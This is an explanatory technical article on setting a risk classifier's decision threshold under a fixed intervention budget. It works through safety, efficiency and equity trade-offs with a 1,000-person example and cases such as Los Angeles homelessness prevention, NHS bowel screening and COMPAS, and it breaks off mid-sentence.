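# Choosing a Classifier's Decision Threshold Under a Fixed Intervention Budget: Safety, Efficiency and Equity

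## What is a decision threshold, and what does a fixed budget change?

A decision threshold, or cutoff, is the risk score at or above which an institution intervenes. A risk score is a statistical model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that a person has, or will have, the outcome of concern. Hospitals use these models to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, and county governments use them to estimate which residents are about to lose their homes. Few institutions can intervene with everybody they would like to. The largest share of the population that they can act on is the intervention budget, or capacity, written C. The cutoff must be high enough that no more than this share of the population scores at or above it.

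### From a score to a decision

The classifier gives a person with characteristics x a score p(x), and τ (tau) is the cutoff. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) select a person if p(x) ≥ τ. They treat the model as already trained and fixed, so only τ remains to be chosen. The same model can give a generous policy with a low cutoff or a strict one with a high cutoff.

Each decision can turn out in one of four ways. If the institution selects someone who is truly high-risk, the result is a true positive, and if it passes that person over, the result is a false negative. Selecting someone who is not high-risk is a false positive, and leaving that person alone is a true negative. "Truly high-risk" here means that the person has the outcome or would develop it, whatever their score. A false positive is needless only in hindsight, since nobody could have known at the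 time which of ten people scoring 0.6 would have been fine.

These counts give three rates, each with a different denominator. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of truly high-risk people whom the institution selects, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of people who are not high-risk whom the institution selects. Precision is the share of selected people who truly are high-risk.

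The base rate, b, is the share of a population that truly is high-risk. A model's precision has to exceed it, because an institution that chose people at random would, on average, get a precision equal to the base rate, as Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) note in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They modelled which people with mental health needs in Johnson County, Kansas, were likely to be booked into jail within a year. The base rate was 12%, and the model's precision was more than four times that.

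A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that of people who score 0.4, about 40% have the outcome. A rough check is possible in Los Angeles County, which uses a model to find residents for its homelessness prevention programme. The trade news site Smart Cities Dive reported that the score estimates the chance of homelessness within 18 months. Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025), in *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, followed 1,285 people whom the county referred for outreach but did not enrol. Their average score was 27.5 out of 100. Within 18 months about 31% had a record of homelessness, after an adjustment to make them comparable with the people who did enrol. The two figures are fairly close, but matching averages is a weak test, because a model could score too high at the top of its range and too low at the bottom and still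 pass.

If scores are calibrated, an institution can add them up to get the expected number of cases. For example, ten people who each score 0.4 should include about four cases. Calibration alone does not make a score useful, because a model that gave everyone the base rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not separate higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

### One thousand people and 120 places

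The example uses an invented population of 1,000 people, in two groups of 500, and a calibrated score that takes only five values. The same score means the same risk in both groups. A calibrated score matches observed frequencies only on average, but the example treats the match as exact. It also assumes that everyone offered a place accepts it.

| Score | People in group A | Truly high-risk in A | People in group B | Truly high-risk in B |
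|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 28 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 30 | 160 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 240 | 12 |
| All | 500 | 122 | 500 | 94 |

The base rate is 0.244 in group A, 0.188 in group B and 0.216 overall. The institution has 120 places, so C is 0.12. If it sets a cutoff of 0.6 for everyone, it selects the 40 people at 0.8 and the 80 people at 0.6, which fills the budget.

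| Result at cutoff 0.6 | Group A | Group B | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Found | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Needlessly selected | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Missed | 68 | 68 | 136 |
| Rightly left alone | 352 | 392 | 744 |
| Recall | 0.443 | 0.277 | 0.370 |
| False positive rate | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.051 |
| Precision | 0.675 | 0.650 | 0.667 |

Two-thirds of the people selected needed the place, but the institution misses 136 of the 216 high-risk people. A high-risk person in group A is much more likely to get a place than one in group B.

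### How low the cutoff can go

Ranking everyone from the highest score down and stopping when the places run out gives the lowest cutoff that the budget allows. This cutoff is usually written τ(C), where C is the share of people the budget covers. Formally, it is the (1 − C) quantile of the scores, the level that a share 1 − C of the scores do not exceed. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the cutoff as a quantile from the start, so choosing it means choosing what fraction of people to flag. With M places for N people, the cutoff can go no lower than the 1 − M/N quantile.

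In the example, that is the 0.88 quantile. The cutoff has to be above the scores of the 880 people who scored 0.4 or less. Any cutoff above 0.4 and up to 0.6 selects the same 120 people, so 0.6 can represent the whole range. An institution can calculate τ(C) from the scores alone as soon as it has them, but it can't calculate its recall until it learns the outcomes.

The floor matters only if the institution wants a threshold below it. If it would ideally help everyone at 0.4 or above, it would select 250 people, so a budget of 120 is binding. If it thought the intervention worthwhile only at 0.8 or above, it would fill 40 of the 120 places, and the budget would make no difference.

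Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 puts 132 of the 216 high-risk people above it, a recall of 0.611, but there are still only 120 places for the 250 people flagged. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, assume that staff reach a random subset of the people flagged, so they multiply recall by the share of flags that staff can act on, here 120/250, or 0.48. The effective recall is 0.293, which means about 63 high-risk people are found, compared with 80 at the stricter cutoff. Fewer are found because random selection gives some places to people scoring 0.4 that would otherwise have gone to people scoring 0.6 and 0.8.

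Los Angeles deliberately runs a similar lottery. *Predicting and Preventing Homelessness in Los Angeles* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that scores about 100,000 recent users of county services, 7% of whom will become homeless. The model produces a high-risk list of about 10,000 people, who become homeless at about 3.5 times the rate of the eligible population. Staff draw names from that list at random. The programme serves only about 700 people a year, with 15 clients per case manager, at a little over $12,000 per household. Random selection is somewhat less precise than working down from the top of the list, but it creates a fair comparison group, which the county is using for a randomised trial with results due in 2027. Even a perfect model would leave most of the roughly 7,000 people heading for homelessness without one of the 700 places available each year.

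Real scores usually take more than five values, but ties still happen. If the example's budget were cut to 100 places, no cutoff would fill it exactly, because a cutoff of 0.6 selects 120 people and a cutoff of 0.8 selects 40. The institution would have to take the 40 and then choose 60 of the 80 people at 0.6 by some other means, such as a lottery.

### Why the cutoff moves and the model stays put

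Post-processing, or post-hoc adjustment, changes how a trained model's outputs become decisions without retraining the model. Moving the cutoff is the simplest form, and often the only one available to an institution, for instance when it has bought the model from a vendor and cannot alter it. Budgets also change more often than models do, as when a ward loses beds or a grant runs out. Singh and colleagues object to methods that build fairness into training because a change in capacity then requires retraining the model. In the example, a cut from 120 places to 40 requires only raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8.

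A model's default cutoff can also leave the budget unused. A rule that maximises overall accuracy selects people who are more likely than not to have the outcome, which for a calibrated score means a cutoff of 0.5. When the outcome is rare, there may be nobody above that cutoff, so a hospital that could offer fifty scans a day might offer none. Fraiman and Fraiman give an artificial example with a base rate of 1% in which the most accurate rule flags no one unless the two classes lie very far apart.

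In a simulation that Chan and colleagues calibrated to sepsis alerts at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, commonly used cutoffs lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best cutoff achieved with the same model. Part of that loss occurs because some people ignore alerts and others ask for help without one, which the 1,000-person example leaves out.

Moving the cutoff cannot change the order in which the model ranks people. Fraiman and Fraiman value the method because it is transparent and reversible, but when they built the budget into a classifier's training, it found more cases than the same kind of classifier whose cutoff they adjusted afterwards.

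Bowel cancer screening in England is a clear example of a changing cutoff, although the score is a laboratory measurement and not the output of a trained model. People post a stool sample, a laboratory measures the blood in it, and anyone above the cutoff is invited for further tests, usually a colonoscopy. Scotland and Wales refer people at 80 micrograms of blood per gram of stool. England used the same test with a cutoff of 120 until 2026, when it began to move to 80. According to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026), referrals will rise from about 2 to about 3 in every 100 people screened, and the programme expects to catch around 600 more cancers early each year.

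The UK's screening advisers had recommended a cutoff of 20, and ministers had agreed, but the programme is stopping at 80 because there are not enough specialists to examine everyone above 20. NIHR's *New pathways could improve bowel screening programme*, a summary from England's public funder of health research, reports an estimate that a cutoff of 120 misses about 51% of cancers, while 20 would find 82%. Whyte and Sun's *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test* (2025) reports that, of the 4.9 million people who completed the test in 2023, 1.8% were above a cutoff of 120, 2.5% above 80 and 7.0% above 20. Even the step to 80 will take until March 2028, to give screening centres time to recruit staff, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026). The budget is also partly a decision,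 because screening shares its colonoscopy places with patients who have symptoms or are under surveillance.

In each of the public programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues worked with, the length of the list was set first and determined the cutoff. Johnson County could reach 500 people in four months. Housing inspectors in San José, California, could not visit all 4,500 of the city's multi-unit properties in a year. For El Salvador's education ministry, the model had to pick out the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.

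### Putting numbers on safety, efficiency and equity

People often argue about cutoffs in terms of safety, efficiency and equity, which need measurable definitions before anyone can compute them. Singh and colleagues take safety to mean a low miss rate, efficiency to mean a low false positive rate, and equity to mean a small recall gap Δ, the largest difference in recall between groups. They weigh all three in a single loss. At cutoff 0.6, the example has a miss rate of 0.630, a false positive rate of 0.051 and a recall gap of 0.166.

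The choice of metric can change the verdict on efficiency. Of the 120 places, 40, or a third, went to people who did not need them, yet the false positive rate is only 5%. That rate is low because its denominator is all 784 people who are not high-risk, a group that is large whenever the outcome is rare. Precision, the share of places that went to high-risk people, is the better measure for a manager who cares about wasted places.

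Safety also depends on the harm that interventions do. Whyte and Sun predict that lowering the threshold from 120 to 80 would raise the yearly number of bleeds from follow-up procedures from 47 to 65, and of perforated bowels from 86 to 117. Some of the people injured will have had nothing seriously wrong with them. Counting needless interventions only under "efficiency" covers the money and staff time they use but leaves out these injuries.

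Equity is the hardest of the three to judge because the result depends on the measure. Group A has much higher recall than group B, but 68 people are missed in each group. Rodolfa and colleagues argue for recall when a programme provides help, since recall measures whether people in need have the same chance of getting it in every group. For punishments, such as the denial of bail, they think the gap in false positives is more likely to be the concern. If selection in this example were a punishment, group A would be worse off, with 6.9% of its low-risk members selected against 3.4% in group B.

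Los Angeles faced this choice with a model that predicts homelessness. According to the California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*, the model had left off the high-risk list 56% of the Black residents who later became homeless, compared with 63% of the White residents and 65% of the Hispanic or Latino residents who did. The difference for Black residents was statistically significant. The Lab, which built the model, decided against an adjustment that would have selected fewer Black people, reasoning that discrimination had already put them at greater risk of homelessness.

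## Does a full budget still leave a trade-off between missed cases and unnecessary interventions?

An institution that has a fixed number of places and fills them all faces no trade-off between safety and efficiency. Any rule that misses fewer high-risk people also reduces needless interventions by the same number. The trade-off usually exists because the number of interventions can change. A hospital that lowers its cutoff and treats more people will miss fewer high-risk patients, but it will also intervene needlessly on more of the others.

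### Why the two errors move together

Suppose the institution has K places and the population contains P truly high-risk people. Everyone in a place is either a high-risk person whom the institution has found or somebody who did not need the place, so

needless interventions = K − found

The institution either finds or misses each high-risk person, so found = P − missed. Putting the two together gives

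needless interventions = K − P + missed

At cutoff 0.6, the example has 120 places, 216 high-risk people and 136 misses, so 120 − 216 + 136 = 40 people are selected needlessly. The number of places (K) and the number of high-risk people (P) do not depend on how the institution picks people. Two rules that fill the same places can therefore differ only in how many high-risk people they find, and each extra one found removes one miss and one needless intervention. The figures for the lotteries below are averages.

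| How the 120 places go out | Found | Missed | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 80 | 136 | 40 |
| Lottery among the 250 people scoring 0.4 or more | 63 | 153 | 57 |
| Lottery among all 1,000 people | 26 | 190 | 94 |
| Perfect knowledge of who is high-risk | 120 | 96 | 0 |

Compared with taking the highest scores, the lottery among 250 people misses 17 more people and makes 17 more needless interventions.

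Attaching costs to the errors does not change the order of these rules. If a needless intervention costs h and a miss costs m, the total cost is h(K − found) + m(P − found), which rearranges to

total cost = hK + mP − (h + m) × found

Only the last term depends on the rule, so the rule with the lowest total loss is the one that finds the most cases, whatever h and m are. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove this in Claim 2.7 of *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, for rules that use exactly the same capacity and any loss that assigns no loss to correct decisions. An institution that thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a needless intervention should therefore choose the same list as one that thinks the opposite, provided both have already decided to fill every place.

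The claim assumes that all missed cases are equally harmful, and so are all unnecessary interventions. If missing one patient would do far more harm than missing another, the best list ranks people by how much they stand to gain, which may differ from their risk. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets up hospital triage this way, with a model that estimates the benefit of giving a particular resource to a particular patient. The claim also doesn't cover a loss that penalizes the recall gap between groups, because two lists with equally many true cases can divide them differently between the groups.

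If every intervention costs the same, the institution finds the most cases by choosing the people with the highest scores. Replacing somebody who scores 0.4 with somebody who scores 0.6 adds 0.2 expected cases without using another place, and the institution can keep swapping until nobody outside the list scores higher than anybody on it. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) reaches the same rule for welfare programmes that can screen only a fixed share of people. The best policy is to rank everyone by their probability of being among the worst-off and work down from the top.

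### The ceiling on recall

An institution cannot flag more high-risk people than it has places, so recall can never exceed K/P, or equivalently C/b, the budget divided by the base rate. In the example, the ceiling is 120/216, or 0.556, and the institution achieves 0.370. No model could meet a board's demand for a recall of 0.6 with 120 places.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe an organisation that wants to identify the poorest 5% of people but can screen only 1%. Even with perfect predictions, it would find only a fifth of them.

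With 120 places for 216 people who need one, the institution would miss 96 of them even with perfect knowledge. The other 40 of its 136 misses come from the score's mistakes. They equal the 40 unnecessary interventions, because each place given to someone who did not need it could have gone to someone who did. Precision, 0.667, is therefore also the number of people in need whom the institution helps, divided by the 120 it could help at most.

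If there are more places than high-risk people, recall can reach 1, but filling every place makes some needless interventions unavoidable. An institution that filled 250 places would intervene needlessly on at least 34 people, however good its model.

### When to leave places empty

The trade-off returns if the institution can leave places unused. Raising the example's cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 fills only 40 places, which avoids 32 unnecessary interventions but adds 48 missed cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each type of error is.

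Take one person with a calibrated score p. Leaving that person alone costs m if they turn out to be high-risk, so the expected cost is pm. Selecting them costs h if they turn out to be fine, so the expected cost is (1 − p)h. The two are equal when p is

t = h / (h + m)

This is the cost-based cutoff. Above t it is better to select the person, and below t it is better not to. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula for medicine from the profit of treating someone who has a disease and the loss from treating someone who does not. It describes the ratio between the two as typically subjective, varying by clinician and patient.

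The harm of missing a case is the harm that intervening would have prevented, so it depends on how well the intervention works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a preventive heart drug with a 1% risk of a side effect as harmful as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, its benefit equals its harm for people whose risk is 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the two are equal at 5%.

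A budget adds one more condition. The expected gain from selecting somebody is pm − (1 − p)h, which equals (h + m)(p − t). It grows with p and is positive only above t. The institution should therefore work down from the highest score and stop when the places run out or the scores fall to t, whichever happens first. The best cutoff under a budget is exactly

max(t, τ(C))

A full budget leaves no trade-off to tune between missed cases and unnecessary interventions. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that if scores tie at the cutoff, a lottery among the tied people can fill any capacity exactly.

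The table applies the rule to three views of what the errors cost, with τ(C) at 0.6.

| Cost of a miss : cost of a needless intervention | t | People scoring t or more | Best cutoff | Places used | Missed | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 0.20 | 560 | 0.60 | 120 | 136 | 40 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 120 | 0.60 | 120 | 136 | 40 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.75 | 40 | 0.75 | 40 | 184 | 8 |

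If a miss is four times as bad as a needless intervention, the institution would ideally select the 560 people who score at least 0.2, although selecting the 310 who score exactly 0.2 would bring no net benefit or harm. The budget runs out before everyone above 0.2 is selected. The next person in the queue scores 0.4, so one more place would bring a net benefit of 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, equal to the harm of one needless intervention. The institution can compare that benefit with the price of adding a place.

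If a missed case and an unnecessary intervention are equally harmful, exactly 120 people score above the 0.5 threshold, which fits the budget. An extra place would have no value, because giving it to someone who scores 0.4 would do more harm than good on average (0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2).

If a needless intervention is three times as bad as a miss, the institution is right to select only the 40 people at 0.8 and leave 80 places empty. Filling those places would find another 48 cases but add 32 needless interventions, which are as bad as 96 misses, so the net harm would equal 48 misses.

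The first two rows have the same best list, even though they differ by a factor of four in how bad a miss is relative to a needless intervention. The list stays the same as long as a needless intervention is no more than one and a half times as bad as a miss. People who disagree about how much worse a miss is can therefore often agree on a list when places are scarce. They need to resolve the disagreement only if t might be above τ(C) or if more places become available.

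Finding τ(C) only requires the model to rank people correctly, but applying t requires scores close to the true risks. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten leaves the ranking intact but turns a 40% risk of cancer into 4%, so a patient who needed a biopsy might decline it. With a full budget, the same mistake would not change who is selected, because the same 120 people would still have the highest scores. But an institution that compared the shrunken scores with a t of 0.2 would select nobody, since the highest score would be 0.08.

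### Net benefit, with and without a limit

Medical researchers use the same costs to judge whether a model is worth using at all. Vickers and Elkin introduced the standard method, decision curve analysis, in 2006. It rests on a quantity called net benefit. For a population of N people,

net benefit = found/N − (needless interventions/N) × t/(1 − t)

The weight t/(1 − t) equals h/m, so it converts a number of needless interventions into the number of found cases that would offset them. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 cases in every 100 people with no needless interventions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that net benefit equals the base rate minus a rescaled expected loss from errors, so at any t the policy with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected loss. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of t, alongside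 the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody.

Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical study of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, in which 10% have high-grade cancer. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold t of 10%, which makes a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. Biopsying all the men in a group of 100 would find 10 cancers and cause 90 needless biopsies, so the net benefit would be zero. Using the model at the same threshold would be equivalent to avoiding about 40 needless biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancer.

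*Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* tested a model that predicts an inflammatory reaction some patients have after surgeons repair an aneurysm with a stent graft. At a threshold of 20%, the model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients in one validation set and 5.9 in a later one. Treating everybody had a net benefit of −4.0, worse than the zero from treating nobody.

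All these figures assume that the clinic can act on everyone at or above t. The next table shows how many cases are found in the 1,000-person example without that assumption.

| t | Net benefit with unlimited places | With 120 places and the best cutoff | With all 120 places filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 102.5 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 8 | −40 |

At t = 0.2, an ordinary decision curve would overstate the benefit by almost half. The usual comparison with treating everybody is also unsuitable, because the institution has only 120 places. A fairer benchmark is to allocate those places by lottery, which gives a net benefit of about 2.

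*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulae for realised net benefit, the net benefit achievable within a resource limit. In one of its cases, a hypothetical model for admitting patients to an intensive care unit, having only three free beds lowers the realised net benefit. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the loss, but with a higher penalty for each false positive. In terms of the cost-based cutoff, a borrowed bed has a larger h and so a higher t. If a miss in the example is weighted 4 and needless use of a borrowed place is weighted 2, the cutoff for borrowed places is 0.33 and the 130 people at 0.4 qualify. If needless use is weighted 3, the cutoff is 0.43 and none of them do.

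In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a real hospital with the same kind of limit. Stanford Hospital planned to use a model that predicts death within 12 months to offer advance care planning, a conversation in which patients set out what care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. Jung and colleagues measured costs as health spending. Missing a suitable patient cost $8,472, and a conversation with an unsuitable one cost $3,324, so t is 3,324/11,796, or about 0.28.

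The general medicine service admitted an average of 9.4 patients a day, and a palliative care nurse judged 29% of 178 reviewed cases suitable. In a simulation of 5,000 days, one conversation a day achieved just under half of the savings possible with no limit. Five a day achieved nearly all of them, because few days had four or more suitable patients. The simulation limited only conversations with suitable patients. Unsuitable patients whom the model flagged also had conversations, but these did not count towards the limit. On a real ward, both groups would compete for the same staff, which could change the result in either direction.

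For a needless intervention, h should include only the harm to the person and any money the institution would otherwise keep. The $3,324 in the Stanford figures is the price of the conversation itself. If the staff are already on the payroll and have nothing more useful to do that day, the hospital saves nothing by leaving a slot empty, and t falls towards zero. Adding the value of the place to h would count scarcity twice, because scarcity already raises the cutoff through τ(C).

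Better predictions also help only if they change who gets a place. *Beyond Accuracy* uses this to explain why models often help more in crowded settings such as emergency triage. In the example, the gain per place is also larger when places are scarce. Compared with a lottery, using the score finds 0.58 more cases per place with 40 places, 0.45 with 120 and 0.31 with 250. The total gain, however, rises from 23 cases to 54 to 78, because the institution has more places to give out well. With 1,000 places, the total gain would be zero because everyone would get a place.

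### When a needless intervention does real harm

In some programmes, a needless intervention does no harm beyond using up a place. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues study unemployment assistance and poverty targeting, and assume that selecting somebody who is not in need does no harm. That makes both h and t zero, so the institution should fill every place. Some people may even benefit from help they did not strictly need, such as a family that gets help with the rent but would have kept its home without it.

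Medical procedures are different because they can harm the patient. Vickers and colleagues note that a prostate biopsy is painful and carries a risk of sepsis, so a cancer-risk threshold below 2 or 3% would be hard to justify, though it might be plausible for a skin biopsy, which is safer. They also think it unreasonable to require a cancer risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy.

In intensive care, treatment can harm the patients with the highest scores. The University of Aberdeen's *Making decisions about who to admit to intensive care* (2020) describes the treatment as invasive and distressing, and says it may do more harm than good to patients who die in hospital or survive with a quality of life they do not value. A model that predicts death would rank many of these patients near the top, and raising the cutoff would increase their share of the patients selected. The hospital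 needs to estimate who would benefit from treatment, because it cannot tell this from the risk of dying.

Some evidence suggests that spare beds go to people with less to gain. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* compared four intensive care units that usually had beds with six that were usually short of them. The units with beds admitted 80.1% of the patients referred to them, and the others admitted 61.6%. The better-supplied units also had higher proportions of patients at both ends of the severity scale, as one would expect if some beds went to people who were too well or too sick to benefit. Doctors in the units short of beds judged more patients too sick to benefit (9.0% against 6.3%). Their patients may have been sicker, or doctors' sense of who would benefit may shift with the number of beds. Under the max rule, a shortage of beds should change τ(C) but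 not t.

Stigma is harder to quantify. A pupil taken out of lessons for extra help misses some teaching and may be left with a label that affects how teachers treat them. If the school ignores these harms because it has 30 places to fill, it is implicitly setting h to zero.

Detention is the clearest case for leaving places empty, since someone held needlessly loses their liberty. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about criminal guilt, and the case for caution is arguably stronger for predictions, because the person has not yet done anything. If a needless detention is treated as ten times as bad as a missed case, t is 10/11, or about 0.91. Nobody in the example scores above 0.8, so an authority that adopted this ratio would leave all 120 places empty.

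## Why does one cutoff detect a larger share of high-risk people in some groups than in others?

With a cutoff of 0.6 for everyone, the institution in the 1,000-person example finds 44% of the high-risk people in group A and 28% of those in group B. The rule doesn't use group membership, so the difference must come from how the scores are spread within each group.

Since calibrated scores add up to the expected number of cases,

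recall at cutoff τ = (sum of the group's scores at or above τ) / (sum of all the group's scores)

In group A, the scores at or above 0.6 add up to 30 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.6 = 54, out of 122 for the whole group. In group B, they add up to 26 out of 94. A group has high recall when most of its total risk belongs to people at or above the cutoff.

Better modelling does not generally remove the difference. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best predictor the data allow will usually perform differently across groups. If the predictor makes the best use of each group's data, the difference comes entirely from the groups' score distributions. This result assumes that the data represent the population and record outcomes without bias.

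A single cutoff can produce different recall across groups because their base rates differ, because the model has less predictive information about one group, or because its scores are miscalibrated for one group.

### Different base rates

A calibrated score combines the evidence about a person with how common the outcome is in that person's group. If the outcome is rarer in one group, the same evidence gives a lower score in that group, and a smaller share of its high-risk people reach the cutoff.

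*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) isolates the effect of base rates in a simulation. The evidence separates high-risk from low-risk people equally well in two groups, but 50% of the first group and 30% of the second are high-risk. A cutoff of 0.5 misses 28.2% of the high-risk people in the first group and 52.6% in the second.

Base rates also seem to explain most of the gap in the 1,000-person example, where they are 24.4% and 18.8%. The score separates high-risk from low-risk people about equally well in the two groups. A randomly chosen high-risk person has a higher score than a randomly chosen low-risk person from the same group 81% of the time in group A and 79% of the time in group B, counting ties as half.

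Real scores can look well calibrated and still detect a much larger share of high-risk people in one group than in another. In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, Boddupalli (2026) trained a model to predict default on 1.34 million loans from the online lender LendingClub. The calibration curves for different income brackets were nearly identical, yet the model detected 72.8% of the defaulters who earned under $50,000 and only 56.0% of those who earned over $100,000. Removing income from the model cut the gap from 16.9 percentage points to 7.5, partly by raising recall for high earners and partly by lowering it for low earners. If a lender used such a score to refuse loans, it would favour high earners, because a larger share of their future defaulters would receive loans.

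### An information gap

Groups with the same base rate can also have very different recall if the institution knows more about one of them. Suppose two groups of 500 people each include 100 who are high-risk. The first group has detailed records, so the model gives 100 people a score of 0.8 and the other 400 a score of 0.05. The second group's records are nearly empty, so the model gives everyone the base rate, 0.2. The institution has 100 places and uses a single cutoff.

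| Group | Scores | Truly high-risk | Places received | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well recorded | 100 people at 0.8, 400 at 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Poorly recorded | 500 people at 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of scores are calibrated and both groups face the same cutoff, but the poorly recorded group gets no interventions. If the records had been equally empty for both groups, everybody would have scored 0.2, and choosing people by lottery would have reached about 10 high-risk people in each group. Better records for one group raise the total number of high-risk people reached from about 20 to 80, but reduce the number reached in the other group from about 10 to none.

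Poor information pulls scores towards the group's base rate, so the institution finds a smaller share of the group's high-risk people when the cutoff is above that rate and a larger share when it is below. With 600 places, the cutoff would fall to 0.2 and the institution would find all 100 high-risk people in the poorly recorded group, compared with 80 in the other. When places are scarce, the cutoff is usually well above the base rate, so poor information reduces the share found.

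Bachmat and Livni Navon define an information gap as tail dominance, which means that at every cutoff above some score, one group has at least as large a share of its members over the cutoff as the other. In their simulation of a resource that only 1% of people can get, most of it goes to the group with the more spread-out scores. As examples of information gaps, they note that medical histories are more complete for some demographic groups than for others, and that grant-makers know less about newly appointed academics than about established ones. However, the definition does not identify what causes tail dominance. In the 1,000-person example, group A has tail dominance over group B even though the score works almost equally well in both.

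The gap may also appear only in part of the score range. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) found that an outreach programme's risk score separated people about equally well across racial and ethnic groups near the top of its range, but less well for Black people in the middle and lower ranges. A programme that expanded by lowering its cutoff could therefore face an information gap it did not have before.

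### Scores that are wrong for one group

One cutoff holds every group to the same standard only if a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from diabetes screening. A model that uses age and body mass index but not race underestimates the risk for Asian Americans and overestimates it for White Americans. A 1.5% cutoff on that model's score corresponds to a true risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients.

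They found the same problem with COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to predict reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with that score.

Miscalibration can greatly reduce a group's recall when places are scarce. Suppose the model in the 1,000-person example halved every score in group B. All 80 people in group A with scores of 0.6 or more would get places. A lottery among the 80 people who now score 0.4 would decide the remaining 40 places. Of those 80 people, 70 are in group A and 10 are group B's highest-risk members. On average, recall would be 0.557 in group A and 0.043 in group B, and the institution would find 72 high-risk people instead of 80.

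Correcting the scores in this case would narrow the gap and find more people. When the gap comes from either of the other two sources, narrowing it would not also find more people, because the single cutoff already finds as many cases as the scores allow.

To check for miscalibration, Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population so that its scores have the same distribution as one group's, then comparing recall between the two. If a difference remains, the same score corresponds to different outcome rates in the two. The check can miss a model that fits one group badly, because such a model can still be calibrated for that group, as with the poorly recorded group above. A model can also be calibrated to recorded outcomes that are biased.

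A small recall gap does not prove that the scores are sound, either. Pfohl and colleagues describe a case in which the features of high-risk people have the same distribution in both groups, and so do the features of low-risk people, but the base rates differ. A model that is not given group membership then has equal recall in both groups at every cutoff, but its scores are too high for the group with the lower base rate and too low for the other.

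### How the gap changes as the cutoff moves

The size of the gap also depends on where the budget puts the cutoff.

| Cutoff | People selected | Recall in A | Recall in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.112 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 0.443 | 0.277 | 0.166 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 0.672 | 0.532 | 0.140 |
| 0.2 | 560 | 0.918 | 0.872 | 0.046 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

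Each time the cutoff is lowered a step, it adds the high-risk people at the next score. The gap widens if that score accounts for a larger share of group A's cases than of group B's, and narrows if it accounts for a smaller share. At 0.6, the new cases are 24.6% of group A's total and 19.1% of group B's, so the gap widens. At 0.4 they are 23.0% and 25.5%, so it starts to close. The share detected starts at 0 and ends at 1 in both groups, so any gap must eventually close.

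A high-risk person in group A is 2.3 times as likely to get a place as one in group B at a cutoff of 0.8, 1.6 times as likely at 0.6 and 1.3 times as likely at 0.4. By this ratio, the groups are least equal at the smallest budget, whereas the difference in their recall is largest at 120 places.

Singh and colleagues also found in real data that the recall gap between groups disappears when nearly everyone is selected. With 25% of people selected, the gap was 0.317 between African American and other defendants in COMPAS data, 0.254 between men and women in US income data, and only 0.009 between patients over and under 80 in a diabetes dataset. When they ignored the budget, their method selected 99% of people and the gap was zero in all three datasets, as it would also be if nobody were selected.

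### Why the usual fairness measures cannot all be equal

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that its precision was the same for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because the measures are tied together by

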